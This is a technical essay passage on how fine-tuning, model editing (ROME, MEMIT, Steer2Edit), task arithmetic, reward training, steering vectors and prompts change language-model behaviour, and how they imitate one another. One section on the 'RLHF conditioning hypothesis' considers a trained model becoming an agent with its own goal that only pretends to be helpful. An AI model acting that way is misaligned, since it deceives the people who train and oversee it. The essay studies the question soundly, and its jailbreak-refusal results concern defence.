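Reward training gives a model very little information per reply. Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If a right-or-wrong mark carries one bit, the model received at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 3 million trainable numbers, which should be more than enough to store that information, and rank-one LoRA did match full fine-tuning in these experiments. The behaviour itself may still be complex, since most of the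 mathematics was presumably in the weights already.

### Editing one association

Sometimes the developer wants to change a single fact. For example, the coffee company may have replaced filter F1 with F2, but the model still outputs F1. Meng and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) for this purpose in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022).

The ROME researchers first looked for where the model recalls a fact. In causal tracing, they scrambled the vectors of the subject's name, then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. A few MLPs in the middle layers mattered most. An MLP contains two matrices, and ROME treats the second one, W, as a memory. Its input vector k is a key, and its output vector v = Wk is the stored value. In the example, the key would represent the coffee machine, and the value would represent what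 the model associates with it, including its filter.

An edit then has three steps:

1. Run the machine's name through the model in several contexts and average the inputs to W. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "F2". A penalty keeps its continuation of "The machine is a ..." close to the original, so that the machine doesn't turn into something else.
3. Change W so that k* returns v*, with as little disturbance to the other keys as possible.

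The third step needs no training, because the best change has an exact formula:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*.

Suppose a memory with two inputs and two outputs returns every key unchanged, and we want to edit it so that k* = (1, 1) returns (3, 1). If C weights all directions equally, the key (1, 0) returns (2, 0) after the edit, a large unwanted change. If ordinary keys instead lie mostly along the first coordinate, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the key (1, 0) returns (1.2, 0), and k* still returns (3, 1). The formula protects common keys by shifting most of the disturbance to rarer ones, so the key (0, 1) now returns (1.8, 1).

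ROME makes one edit at a time. Its successor MEMIT handles many together, with the new keys as the columns of K₁ and their values as the columns of V₁:

ΔW = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This formula minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations, so the edited weights may reproduce the new ones only approximately. In the two-number example, k* would return about (2.05, 1) instead of (3, 1). In practice, the developer chooses how heavily to count the old associations.

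MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), it starts at the lowest of the chosen layers and gives each one an equal share of the remaining difference. An edit in one layer alters the inputs to the next, so MEMIT recalculates the keys and the remaining difference at each layer, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its derivation.

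*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) criticizes MEMIT because its update has no explicit constraint to protect what the model already gets right. This is a little harsh, since C does represent the old keys, but it only penalizes changes to their outputs. AlphaEdit (2024) prevents such changes for a chosen set of keys by projecting the update onto directions orthogonal to those keys. If every old key in the example lay along the first coordinate, (1, 0) would return exactly (1, 0) after the edit.

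The stricter rule leaves less room for the edit. *Steer2Edit*, which proposes a competing method, adapted AlphaEdit to make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat refuse harmful requests disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The refusal rate went from 49.9 to 50.3 per cent. AlphaEdit was built to edit facts, and this version changed only one layer, so the result is weak evidence of how well AlphaEdit does its original task. It suggests that a general disposition like refusal has no single key to edit.

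### Adding and subtracting models

Fine-tuned models can themselves provide the material for an edit. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtract the weights of a model before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards and call the difference a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, θ_new = θ + λτ

Setting λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction. For small changes, the model's output changes roughly in proportion to λ, so reversing the sign should roughly reverse the effect. The models must have the same architecture and normally the same starting weights.

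In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Each figure covers 1,000 generated texts. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
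| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8 | 16.4 |

Training on bad examples and subtracting the resulting weight change worked better here than training on good examples. The random vector is a useful control because it shows that the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

A task vector also contains whatever else the training examples had in common, such as their format or subject. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, therefore fine-tune two copies of the model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtract one from the other:

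θ_new = θ + λ(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

Whatever the two training runs share largely cancels out, which is also why activation steering uses contrasting pairs. The coffee company could train one copy to recommend only its own grinders and another to recommend only its rivals'. Wang, Zhou and colleagues do much the same with writing styles in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, using λ to set the style's strength.

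Developers can also add several vectors. *Personality Vector* (2025) combined a vector for a historical character, at a strength of 0.6, with one for a personality trait, at 1.4, aiming to produce, for example, a more extroverted Beethoven. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such sums rely on the vectors being nearly perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for image classifiers typically were, except when the tasks were similar. But a network's output isn't linear in its weights, so a sum of two good edits can have effects that neither has alone.

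### From a steering vector to a weight edit

Weight arithmetic requires at least one fine-tuning run for each behaviour. *Steer2Edit* avoids this by starting from a steering vector, which takes only contrasting replies and some averaging. Instead of adding the vector v to the activations at run time, it uses v to decide which parts of the network to edit. These parts are the output matrices of single attention heads and the output columns of single MLP neurons. Each part W_i receives a rank-one change

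ΔW_i = λ_i û_i k̂_iᵀ

which takes three steps to calculate:

1. The output direction û_i is v_i, the steering vector for that layer, scaled to length 1. The edit can then move the output only along v_i.
2. The input direction k̂_i is W_iᵀv_i, also scaled to length 1. The edit thus acts most strongly on the inputs for which the part already wrote along v_i.
3. The strength λ_i depends on g_i, the cosine of the angle between v_i and the part's output for an average input. Parts that support the behaviour get a positive λ_i, and parts that oppose it get a negative one.

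The formula for the strength is

λ_i = sign(g_i) · max(|g_i| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings that control how large and how concentrated the edits are. With ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a part with g = 0.1 stays unchanged, one with g = 0.3 gets a strength of 1, and one with g = −0.2 gets −0.33. This threshold matters a great deal. When the developers removed it and edited everything, LLaMA-3-8B scored zero on all three tests of general ability.

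A search on separate data finds the settings in minutes. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, whereas shortening a model's written reasoning took small changes to many MLP neurons.

| Model and target | Target score before → after | General ability before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, refusing jailbreaks | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, refusing jailbreaks | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
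| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusing jailbreaks | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, preferring true answers | 40.3 → 53.1 | 65.8 → 62.7 |

At equal general ability, *Steer2Edit* reports average advantages over the best steering method of 17.2 per cent for refusal, 9.8 per cent for truthfulness and 12.2 per cent for shorter reasoning. On the 70-billion-parameter model, however, editing the weights lowered the general score by almost a third, and steering lowered it by nearly as much in its best result, 79.4 per cent refusals.

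Fine-tuning on the same small set of refusals also raised the refusal rate, but it made the model refuse harmless requests too. Rank-one LoRA had hardly any effect. It worked well in Thinking Machines' experiments, so the cause may be the small dataset or the training settings rather than the rank.

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested Steer2Edit against their own method, which also writes along the steering vector but chooses the input direction so that the average input triggers the edit. In Llama 3.1, with a prompt that called for evil replies, Steer2Edit cut the "evil" score from 95.4 to 0.1 and their method cut it to 0.5, while ordinary steering cut it only to 58.7. Steer2Edit also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3 to 63.6, while their method left it unchanged. Each team's comparison favours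 its own method, but both found that weight edits worked better than adding the vector at run time.

Perin and colleagues still found this advantage when they applied both methods at the same layer and tried a range of strengths for each. A likely reason is that an edited matrix adds λ(k̂ · h)û to its output, where h is its input. The amount added therefore varies from token to token, much as it does in the PSR method.

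### Choosing the pretraining data

The earliest way to influence the weights is to choose the training data. Pretraining minimizes a sum of losses over documents, Σ_i w_i L_i(θ). Filtering out a document sets its w_i to zero, and including it twice doubles w_i. Later steps don't have to suppress what the model never learned, so filtering may hold up better against tampering.

Filtering is hard because the unwanted documents are usually rare. A collection of a billion documents might include 100,000 reviews of rival grinders. A classifier that finds 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else would miss 1,000 reviews and delete about 10 million harmless documents. Running a keyword search first reduces the number of harmless documents deleted, but it misses reviews that use unexpected words. The model may also learn the same opinions from forum posts, or infer them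 from specifications and prices.

The developer can judge the filter's effect only after training a model, and a fair comparison needs a second model trained without the filter. Testing on small models takes less compute, though they may not behave as a large one will. A developer who wants to add material rather than remove it can wait until midtraining, as the Olmo 3 team did.

### What each method leaves behind

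| Method | What the developer needs | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | Wanted replies; all the weights; memory for training | A complete new model |
| LoRA | Wanted replies or rewards; the original weights | A small removable file, or a complete model after merging |
| Reward training | Requests and a scoring method, or pairs of replies for DPO | A complete new model or a LoRA file |
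| ROME and MEMIT | The new facts; a sample of ordinary text; access to weights and activations | One or more altered matrices |
| Weight arithmetic | One or more fine-tuned versions of the same model | A complete new model, plus a vector that others can reuse |
| Steer2Edit | Contrasting replies; access to weights and activations | Altered heads and neurons, often in many layers |
| Data selection | The pretraining collection and a full training run | A model with no unfiltered version |

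If a company orders fine-tuning for a model it rents, the owner may keep the resulting weights.

Some of these forms are interchangeable. Anyone with both the original and the altered weights can subtract one from the other and store the difference. For a ROME edit to a 4096 × 4096 matrix, that difference fits into two vectors with 8,192 numbers in total. For a merged LoRA, the rank of the difference shows the rank the developer chose. This subtraction doesn't work for data selection unless the developer also did a second training run without the filter.

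## Can conditioning and weight changes imitate each other?

Two interventions imitate each other perfectly if each possible reply to every request has the same probability under both. Some run-time methods meet this standard for a particular kind of weight change, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. The exact result for written prompts is weaker because the weight change that reproduces a prompt's effect has to be recalculated for every token.

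### Reward training as conditioning

Reward training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, P_ref. Without the KL term, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out. With the KL term, the best distribution is

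P\*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for request x add up to 1. Substituting this into the training objective gives

J = β log Z − β · KL(P_θ ‖ P\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the weights, and the second is zero only when the model's distribution equals P\*.

Suppose the original model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first has a reward of 0, the second has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5. The first answer stays at 0.9, and the second becomes 0.1 × e², or about 0.74. Dividing both by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Adding 2 to the second answer's logit had the same effect in the earlier example. J is 0.25 with these probabilities, compared with 0.10 for the untrained model and −0.15 for a model that always gives the second answer.

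The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence. Here P_ref is the prior and exp(r/β) takes the place of the second factor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests a reward that makes the match exact. People estimate the probability that a reply has some property, and the reward is the logarithm of their estimate. If β is 1 and the estimates are right, P\* is the original model's distribution given that the reply has the property.

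For a strict rule, Korbak and colleagues replace the exponential with 1 for permitted replies and 0 for forbidden ones. If the coffee company's assistant recommends a rival in 60 per cent of replies, the company's own grinder in 30 per cent and nothing in 10 per cent, a rule against recommending rivals changes those shares to 0, 75 and 25 per cent.

A program can sample from P\* without changing the weights, by drawing replies from the original model and rejecting some of them. In the two-answer example, it always accepts the second answer, accepts the first with probability e⁻², or about 0.14, and draws again after a rejection. The second answer then makes up 45 per cent of the accepted replies, and each accepted reply takes about 4.5 draws on average. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuning and run-time methods of this kind as two ways of approximating the same target.

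Mistakes in the reward affect both the sampler and the trained model, but the two otherwise fail in different ways. The trained model needs only one draw, but its network may be unable to represent P\*, and its training covers only some requests. On an unfamiliar request, the sampler still scores the replies it draws, while the trained model depends on how well its training generalizes.

### Estimating future reward

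The formula describes whole replies, but a language model generates one token at a time. To sample from P\* without discarding drafts, the program must know how each possible next token affects the reward that the finished reply will earn. It therefore needs

V(y_≤t) = E_ref[exp(r/β) | y_≤t]

V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the original model might finish the reply after the tokens y_≤t. Adding log V to each candidate token's logit gives exactly P\*.

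For example, the original model might begin a reply with either "Our" or "Many", each with a probability of 0.5. It goes on to recommend the company's own grinder 90 per cent of the time after "Our" and 20 per cent after "Many". Recommending that grinder earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β is again 0.5. V is therefore 6.75 for "Our" and 2.28 for "Many". The difference between their logarithms is 1.09, which raises the probability of "Our" to 0.75.

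A program that waited until the assistant was about to name a product would not affect the first word. It would produce the recommendation in 82 per cent of replies, compared with 90 per cent under P\*. A longer reply contains many such early choices, and the program cannot evaluate them with a fixed table of token scores. It has to complete many trial replies or use another model that predicts V.

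*Proxy tuning* supplies the prediction with a pair of small models. The developer fine-tunes a small model, keeps an untuned copy and adds the difference between their logits to those of a large model:

z = z_large + (z_small,tuned − z_small,untuned)

Proxy tuning has the same form as DExperts, but it is meant to give a large model the effect of fine-tuning without training it. Suppose fine-tuning raises a small model's probability of naming a company's brand rather than a rival's from 0.2 to 0.6. Its odds go from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of six. Proxy tuning multiplies the large model's odds by the same factor, so a probability of 0.5 becomes about 0.86.

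The formula for P\* explains why this can work. If reward training has brought the small model to its own P\*, the difference between the tuned and untuned logits is log V, apart from a constant that affects every token equally. But this V averages over the ways the *small* model would finish the reply, so the correction is right for the large model only if its replies would turn out similarly. For example, if the small model can't identify which brands belong to rivals, the difference in its logits won't provide a useful correction.

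Like DExperts, proxy tuning runs two extra models at every token, and all three models must share a vocabulary. If the small and large untuned models were identical, no proxy would be needed, and their logits would cancel, leaving exactly the tuned model.

### Does reward training only condition the model?

P\* describes only outputs, and two networks can compute the same outputs differently. The difference matters when the model receives requests unlike those in training. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", where RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means reward training with a reward model. On this hypothesis, a pretrained model predicts how a text that begins with the prompt would continue, and reward training does something similar to prompting by fixing a condition such as "a helpful assistant wrote the following". The alternative is that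 training turns the predictor into an agent that pursues some goal of its own and may give good replies only as a means to it.

Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and they describe two ways it could fail. First, to predict what people write, a model needs some ability to represent how they plan. A model trained to be helpful might keep that planning ability and use it directly, while losing the rest of the predictor. Second, a trained model has to store the condition in its weights instead of receiving it from a prompt. If the condition is complicated, a simple goal combined with the ability to infer what earns reward might take less storage.

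One reason to favour the hypothesis is that training starts from a model that is presumably a predictor, and a KL penalty or pretraining text mixed into the reward training should help keep it one. But the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, an explicit penalty yielded no more gold reward than stopping early. Hubinger and colleagues infer that stopping early may work about as well, though they concede that the proof doesn't cover it.

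The formula multiplies the probabilities of two replies with equal rewards by the same factor, so the ratio between them must stay the same. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can check this. In practice, reward-trained models often settle on one of several equally good ways to answer, which researchers call mode collapse. A model that does this hasn't reached P\*. This weakens the argument that the mathematics guarantees a conditioned predictor, though it doesn't make the model an agent.

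Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model ends up with. A model conditioned on "this is a very helpful AI" could earn the same reward on every training request as one conditioned on "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues rely on conceptual arguments here and have not settled the question by experiment.

### A prompt as a weight change for one token

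With prompts, the question runs in the opposite direction, from the context to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, look at a single layer and a single token. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the MLP when the prompt is absent, and a + δ the vector when it is present. The MLP first multiplies this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the prompt, one can add

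ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to W, where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of a's entries. Multiplying by a gives (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ, which is exactly W(a + δ). The patch has rank one, and among all the matrices that achieve this it has the smallest entries, measured by the sum of their squares.

Suppose W leaves the first of two numbers alone and doubles the second, so W = diag(1, 2). For some token a is (1, 0), and the prompt adds δ = (0, 1). Then Wδ is (0, 2), and

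ΔW = [0 0; 2 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. With the prompt, the original matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 2). Without the prompt, the patched matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) as well.

If another token has the vector (1, 1) and the prompt has no effect on it, the right result is (1, 2), but the patched matrix gives (1, 4). Like a fine-tuning step, the patch changes the output for every vector except those perpendicular to a, such as (0, 1). The patch is ROME's formula with a as the key, W(a + δ) as the new value and all directions weighted equally.

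Real layers also add the attention output directly to the MLP's output, so an exact match requires a second change that adds δ at the end. With both changes in every layer, Dherin and colleagues reproduced the activations of a 10-layer network to about one part in a million.

Many current models lack the constant terms, or biases, that could hold this second change. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, put it elsewhere. In Gemma 3, for example, they changed a vector of scaling factors at the end of the MLP. They prompted the 1-billion-parameter version to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then had a patched copy write the forecast without the prompt. At 32-bit precision, the two models chose the same token every time. At the lower precision commonly used in practice,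 they agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, or on all of them with a more stable version of the formula.

But their program computed new patches before every token, and each set of patches also incorporated the tokens generated so far. Computing the patches required first running the original model with the full prompt, so the method saves no computation. Goldwaser and colleagues present it as a description of what context does.

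Even as a description, it explains less than it may seem to. The formula works for any δ, whatever its cause, so random noise added to *a* would also have a rank-one patch. Dherin and colleagues also show that the patches from successive prompt tokens can be written as gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model, but they acknowledge that the same is true of any series of additions to a matrix.

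Their experiment is better evidence. They gave a small transformer examples of a linear function in its context and computed the corresponding patches, then fine-tuned a copy on the same examples. The patches and the fine-tuning reduced the error in much the same way and changed the weights in similar directions. This supports an analogy between learning from a prompt and learning by training, at least for linear functions.

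### One weight change for the whole prompt

To replace a prompt permanently, a single matrix M must satisfy Ma_i = Wδ_i for every token i. For the two tokens in the example, M = [0 0; 2 −2] works, adding (0, 2) to the result for (1, 0) and nothing to the result for (1, 1). But if the prompt also has no effect on a third token, (0, 1), this matrix wrongly adds (0, −2) to its result, and no other M fits all three. The least-squares fit, M = [0 0; 4/3 −2/3], is off by 2/3 for each token. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they can fit many more tokens, but the pattern for the remaining tokens isn't guaranteed to be linear.

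Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, apply this compromise to every layer of a language model. They run sample tasks with the instruction and record the attention outputs. They then run the same tasks without it and compute, for one layer at a time,

M = (Σ_i Wδ_i a_iᵀ)(Σ_i a_i a_iᵀ)⁻¹

They add M, scaled by a step size, to the layer's matrix and the average δ to its bias, then move to the next layer, using the weights already patched. A penalty on large entries makes the fit more stable. The calculation closely resembles MEMIT's, but the new values come from the model's own behaviour under a prompt.

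Gemma 3 1B, with this patch in place of the instruction, did well on some tasks and badly on others:

| Task | Accuracy with the prompt (%) | Accuracy with the patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100 | 100 |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up an entry in an invented list of 32 | 100 | 91 |

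The arithmetic tasks needed only ten examples. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch reduced toxicity from 90.5 to 6.2 per cent, and the prompt to 6.7 per cent. But similarity to reference rewrites was 62.2 with the patch and 68.1 with the prompt, so the patched model probably lost more of the comments' meaning.

Mazzawi and colleagues describe the results for translation and capitals as highly comparable to prompting, but the capitals results make that hard to accept. They also report that recall of the invented lists fell significantly when the questions were worded differently from the samples. All these instructions are short. The coffee company's rule, with its exception for questions about compatibility, would be a harder test.

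*Context distillation* pursues the same goal by training. The original model with the prompt c serves as the teacher, and a copy without the prompt is the student:

1. Collect requests x like those that users will send.
2. Have the teacher answer each request with the prompt in place, and record its probabilities for every next token.
3. Show the student the same request and reply without the prompt.
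4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

The loss is

L(θ′) = E_x[KL(P_θ(· | c, x) ‖ P_θ′(· | x))]

where θ stands for the teacher's fixed weights and θ′ for the student's. The static patch matches activations layer by layer, but here only the output probabilities have to agree. The student is therefore free to reach them in its own way, which makes the task easier.

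If the loss were zero for every possible request, the student would be a perfect replacement for the prompted model, but the developer can only train on a sample of requests. If no customer in the sample asks whether a rival's filter fits, the student may learn to avoid rivals without learning the exception, even though c plainly includes it. The prompt must also stay the same. If the company puts today's stock levels into it, the student will keep using the levels from the day of training.

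Distillation can also move other run-time methods into the weights, since the teacher can be a steered model or one that returns the best of several replies. Supervised fine-tuning can take in material that wouldn't fit in a prompt, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend it for conditions too long for the model's context.

### Steering vectors and biases

The match between steering and weight changes is much simpler. A layer with a bias computes Wh + b. Adding a steering vector αv to its output gives

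Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

so the developer can store the sum b + αv as the new bias. The two models then perform the same calculation, and no test of their replies could tell them apart. If the architecture has no bias at that point, the developer has to add one.

However, a bias acts on every token, so it can replace the steering vector only if the vector does too. It can't reproduce steering that starts after the prompt or covers only a few tokens, and it can't vary α between requests.

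Some steering methods that depend on the activation can also be built into the weights exactly. To remove a behaviour, a program can subtract the part of each activation h that lies along a unit vector v, which gives h − v(v · h). Since h is a sum of outputs from earlier parts of the network, the developer can instead remove v from every matrix that contributes to the sum. *WAQS* (2026) derives a more flexible kind of steering that multiplies h by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector, so it can be built into the weights too. The PSR method doesn't belong to this group because its ReLU switches the steering on and off, but its formula is that of a single MLP neuron, which a developer could add to the network.

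In the other direction, a weight change adds ΔWh to a layer's output. As with the edits by Steer2Edit, this usually varies between tokens, and *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Any weight change can be split into

ΔWh = ΔWh̄ + ΔW(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the average activation. The first part is constant, so a steering vector can reproduce it exactly. The second part is what the vector misses.

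Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes*, tested what happens without the second part. They removed the least important tenth of the components of one matrix in RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The model's accuracy at identifying people's professions from short biographies rose from 64.5 to 71.9 per cent. When they restored the matrix and instead added the average shift, ΔWh̄, at every token, accuracy was 71.8 to 72.0 per cent, depending on how much data they used to compute the average.

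Huang and colleagues call these shifts "steering prompts", but they are vectors rather than text. The result covers one matrix in one model, and two methods with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Still, it suggests that the part that varies between tokens is sometimes unimportant. That part clearly mattered in the PSR experiments when the intervention was limited to one layer.

Steering vectors can also reproduce the effect of text in a prompt. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) took 30 prompts for Gemma-2-2B, each with a suffix that a search had optimized to produce a German-language behaviour. It measured how each suffix changed the activations and used the change as a steering vector. A vector from the prompt's own suffix worked for 15 of the 30 prompts, or 19 at double strength. The average of all 30 vectors worked for 20, or 24 at double strength,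 probably because averaging removes the peculiarities of individual suffixes.

Making a steering vector match a prompt exactly is harder. Zhu and Zhu show that adding a vector to a token changes both how much attention the token receives and what it contributes. To match the prompt, a single vector has to produce the right change in both, in all the attention heads at once.

### How close is each match?

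| Intervention | Imitation | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Reward training with a KL penalty | Rejection sampling from the original model | Exact if training reaches P\*, which it may not |
| Constant steering vector at every token | New bias | Exact |
| Removing a direction at every layer | Edited matrices | Exact |
| Prompt | Rank-one patches in every layer | Exact for one token after one particular text |
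| Prompt | Static patch | Approximate |
| Prompt | Context distillation | Approximate, and untested outside the sampled requests |
| Fine-tuning a large model | Proxy tuning | Approximate |
| Weight change | Average activation shift | Approximate, unless ΔWh is the same for every token |

None of these results gives a way to find a written prompt for an arbitrary weight change, and some changes may have none.

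Small errors can also add up over a long reply. If two models choose the same next token 99 per cent of the time, their 200-token replies will be identical only about 13 per cent of the time. Many of the differences will be harmless, such as "sorry" instead of "unfortunately". But after a difference, each model continues from its own text, so a test that compares single tokens after the same text can miss a change in the assistant's final recommendation. Goldwaser and colleagues used this kind of test. Whenever the patched copy and the original model disagreed, they made the copy continue from the original's token.

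## What can only one of them achieve?

For any single token, a weight change can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, but some weight changes have effects that no prompt can match. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, trace this to what a network learns when it is trained to predict. They argue that a well-trained predictor behaves like a Bayesian reasoner that starts from the range of tasks in its training data and infers the current task from the text so far. A prompt then serves as evidence about the task, so it can shift belief among the tasks that training covered but can't easily add a new one.

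### Prompts as evidence

In this account, a task is a probability distribution over sequences. Each training step picks a task τ at random, generates sequences from it and adjusts the weights to predict them better. The predictor with the lowest average loss is

P(x_n | x_<n) = Σ_τ P(x_n | x_<n, τ) · P(τ | x_<n)

where x_n is the next token and x_<n is everything before it. This predictor averages the predictions for all tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the sequence so far. Any other predictor has an extra average loss equal to a KL divergence, which is zero only if its predictions are the same. A flexible enough network should therefore approach the formula as training continues. During use, the task probabilities change with every token.

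Coin flips make this concrete. Let each task be a coin with some fixed probability of heads, its bias, and suppose that training covers all biases equally. After k heads in n flips, the best predictor gives heads a probability of

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose a developer wants this predictor to treat every sequence as coming from a coin with a bias of 0.2. After a prompt of three tails, the prediction is 1/5, which is right for the next flip. But three flips are weak evidence, and a single head would raise the prediction to 2/6, or 0.33. After a prompt of 200 heads and 800 tails, the prediction is 0.2006, and another head hardly changes it. With a long enough prompt, the predictor can get as close to the single coin as the developer likes.

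A harder case is an even mixture of two coins, where half the sequences come from a coin with a bias of 0.2 and half from a coin with a bias of 0.8. After ten heads in a row, the odds favour the second coin by 4¹⁰, or about a million, to one, so a predictor built for this mixture gives heads a probability of 0.8. The all-biases predictor gives 11/12, or about 0.92, because it still allows for coins with a bias above 0.8.

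A prompt can correct this error at one point but not everywhere. A prompt of two heads and two tails lowers the prediction after ten more heads to 13/16, or 0.81. But after one more head, the prompted predictor gives 4/7, or 0.57, while the right answer for the mixture is 0.68. A longer balanced prompt keeps the predictions closer to those for a fair coin, and neither coin is fair.

No other sequence of flips works either. After k heads in n flips, the predictor's belief in a bias θ is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k). The logarithm of this is

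k log θ + (n − k) log(1 − θ)

Both terms curve downwards, so their sum does too and has only one peak, at k/n. The mixture needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. More evidence makes the mismatch worse, because the variance of the belief is at most about 1/(4n), which shrinks towards zero however the flips land.

The result depends on the predictor's training data. If training included only coins with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both biases equally likely. An unusual prompt can even make the predictor much less certain about which kind of coin it has. Suppose 99 per cent of the training coins were fair and 1 per cent always landed on tails. Seven tails in a row would raise the probability of an always-tails coin from 1 to 56 per cent.

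The limit also applies only to a single fixed prompt. If a program chose at random between a prompt for the 0.2 coin and a prompt for the 0.8 coin, the sequences it generated would have nearly the right distribution. Similarly, the coffee company could test two tones of voice by choosing one of two system prompts at the start of each conversation.

### The coin experiments

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on two small networks: a transformer with a single attention layer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained both on sequences of 100 flips from coins of every bias, then adapted them to one of the two targets using sequences of 50 flips. They then measured the extra loss on 2,048 new sequences of 200 flips, compared with a predictor that knew which coin produced each sequence.

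The experiments used four kinds of prefix, each six positions long. The first was the best of all 64 possible sequences of real flips. Two others replaced each flip with a trained pair of numbers, and the fourth, a soft prompt, used a trained vector of 128 numbers at each position. The experiments also tested five ways of changing the weights: training the input layer, the output layer, both of these layers, or the whole network, and using LoRA, which was tested only on the transformer.

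For the single coin, soft prompts were the only prefixes that reached the optimum, though most of the weight changes also performed very well. Six real flips are too few to determine the coin's bias. For example, one head and five tails give a predicted probability of heads of 0.25 but leave a wide range of biases plausible.

For the two-coin mixture, no prefix reached the optimum in either network, and extending the soft prompt to 25 vectors made no real difference. Training all the weights reached it, as did LoRA in the transformer and two of the input- and output-layer variants in the LSTM. However, a network tuned to two coins would do worse on the coins it originally learned.

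The proof about single peaks applies only to prompts made of real flips. A soft prompt can put the network into a state that no sequence of flips would produce, so the evidence that soft prompts fail on the mixture is only experimental. Soft prompts even made an *untrained* transformer predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, although its performance fell quickly beyond 50 flips. They had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

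### Tasks unlike anything in training

The Bayesian account also implies that a prompt can't select a task outside the predictor's range. For example, no prompt can make the all-biases predictor follow a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails. Its prediction depends only on the number of heads and tails in the sequence so far, so after four of each it gives heads a probability of 0.5, however regular the pattern. A particular bias that didn't come up in training is still within range, because similar biases did.

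Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found the same kind of failure in sorting. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to put ten digits in ascending order, and it got 91 per cent of the sequences completely right. When they then tried to make it sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy, but prefix-tuning with one trained vector stayed at 0 per cent.

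Their explanation starts from the attention formula. If a prefix takes a share α of a head's attention, the head's output changes from o to

(1 − α)o + αv

where v is the value vector of the prefix. Suppose the head gave 60 per cent of its attention to one digit and 30 per cent to another. If the prefix takes half of the total, those shares fall to 30 and 15 per cent, but the first digit still gets twice as much as the second. The trained network attended to the smallest digits first, and descending order requires it to start with the largest. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that compute queries and keys, and so reverse this preference.

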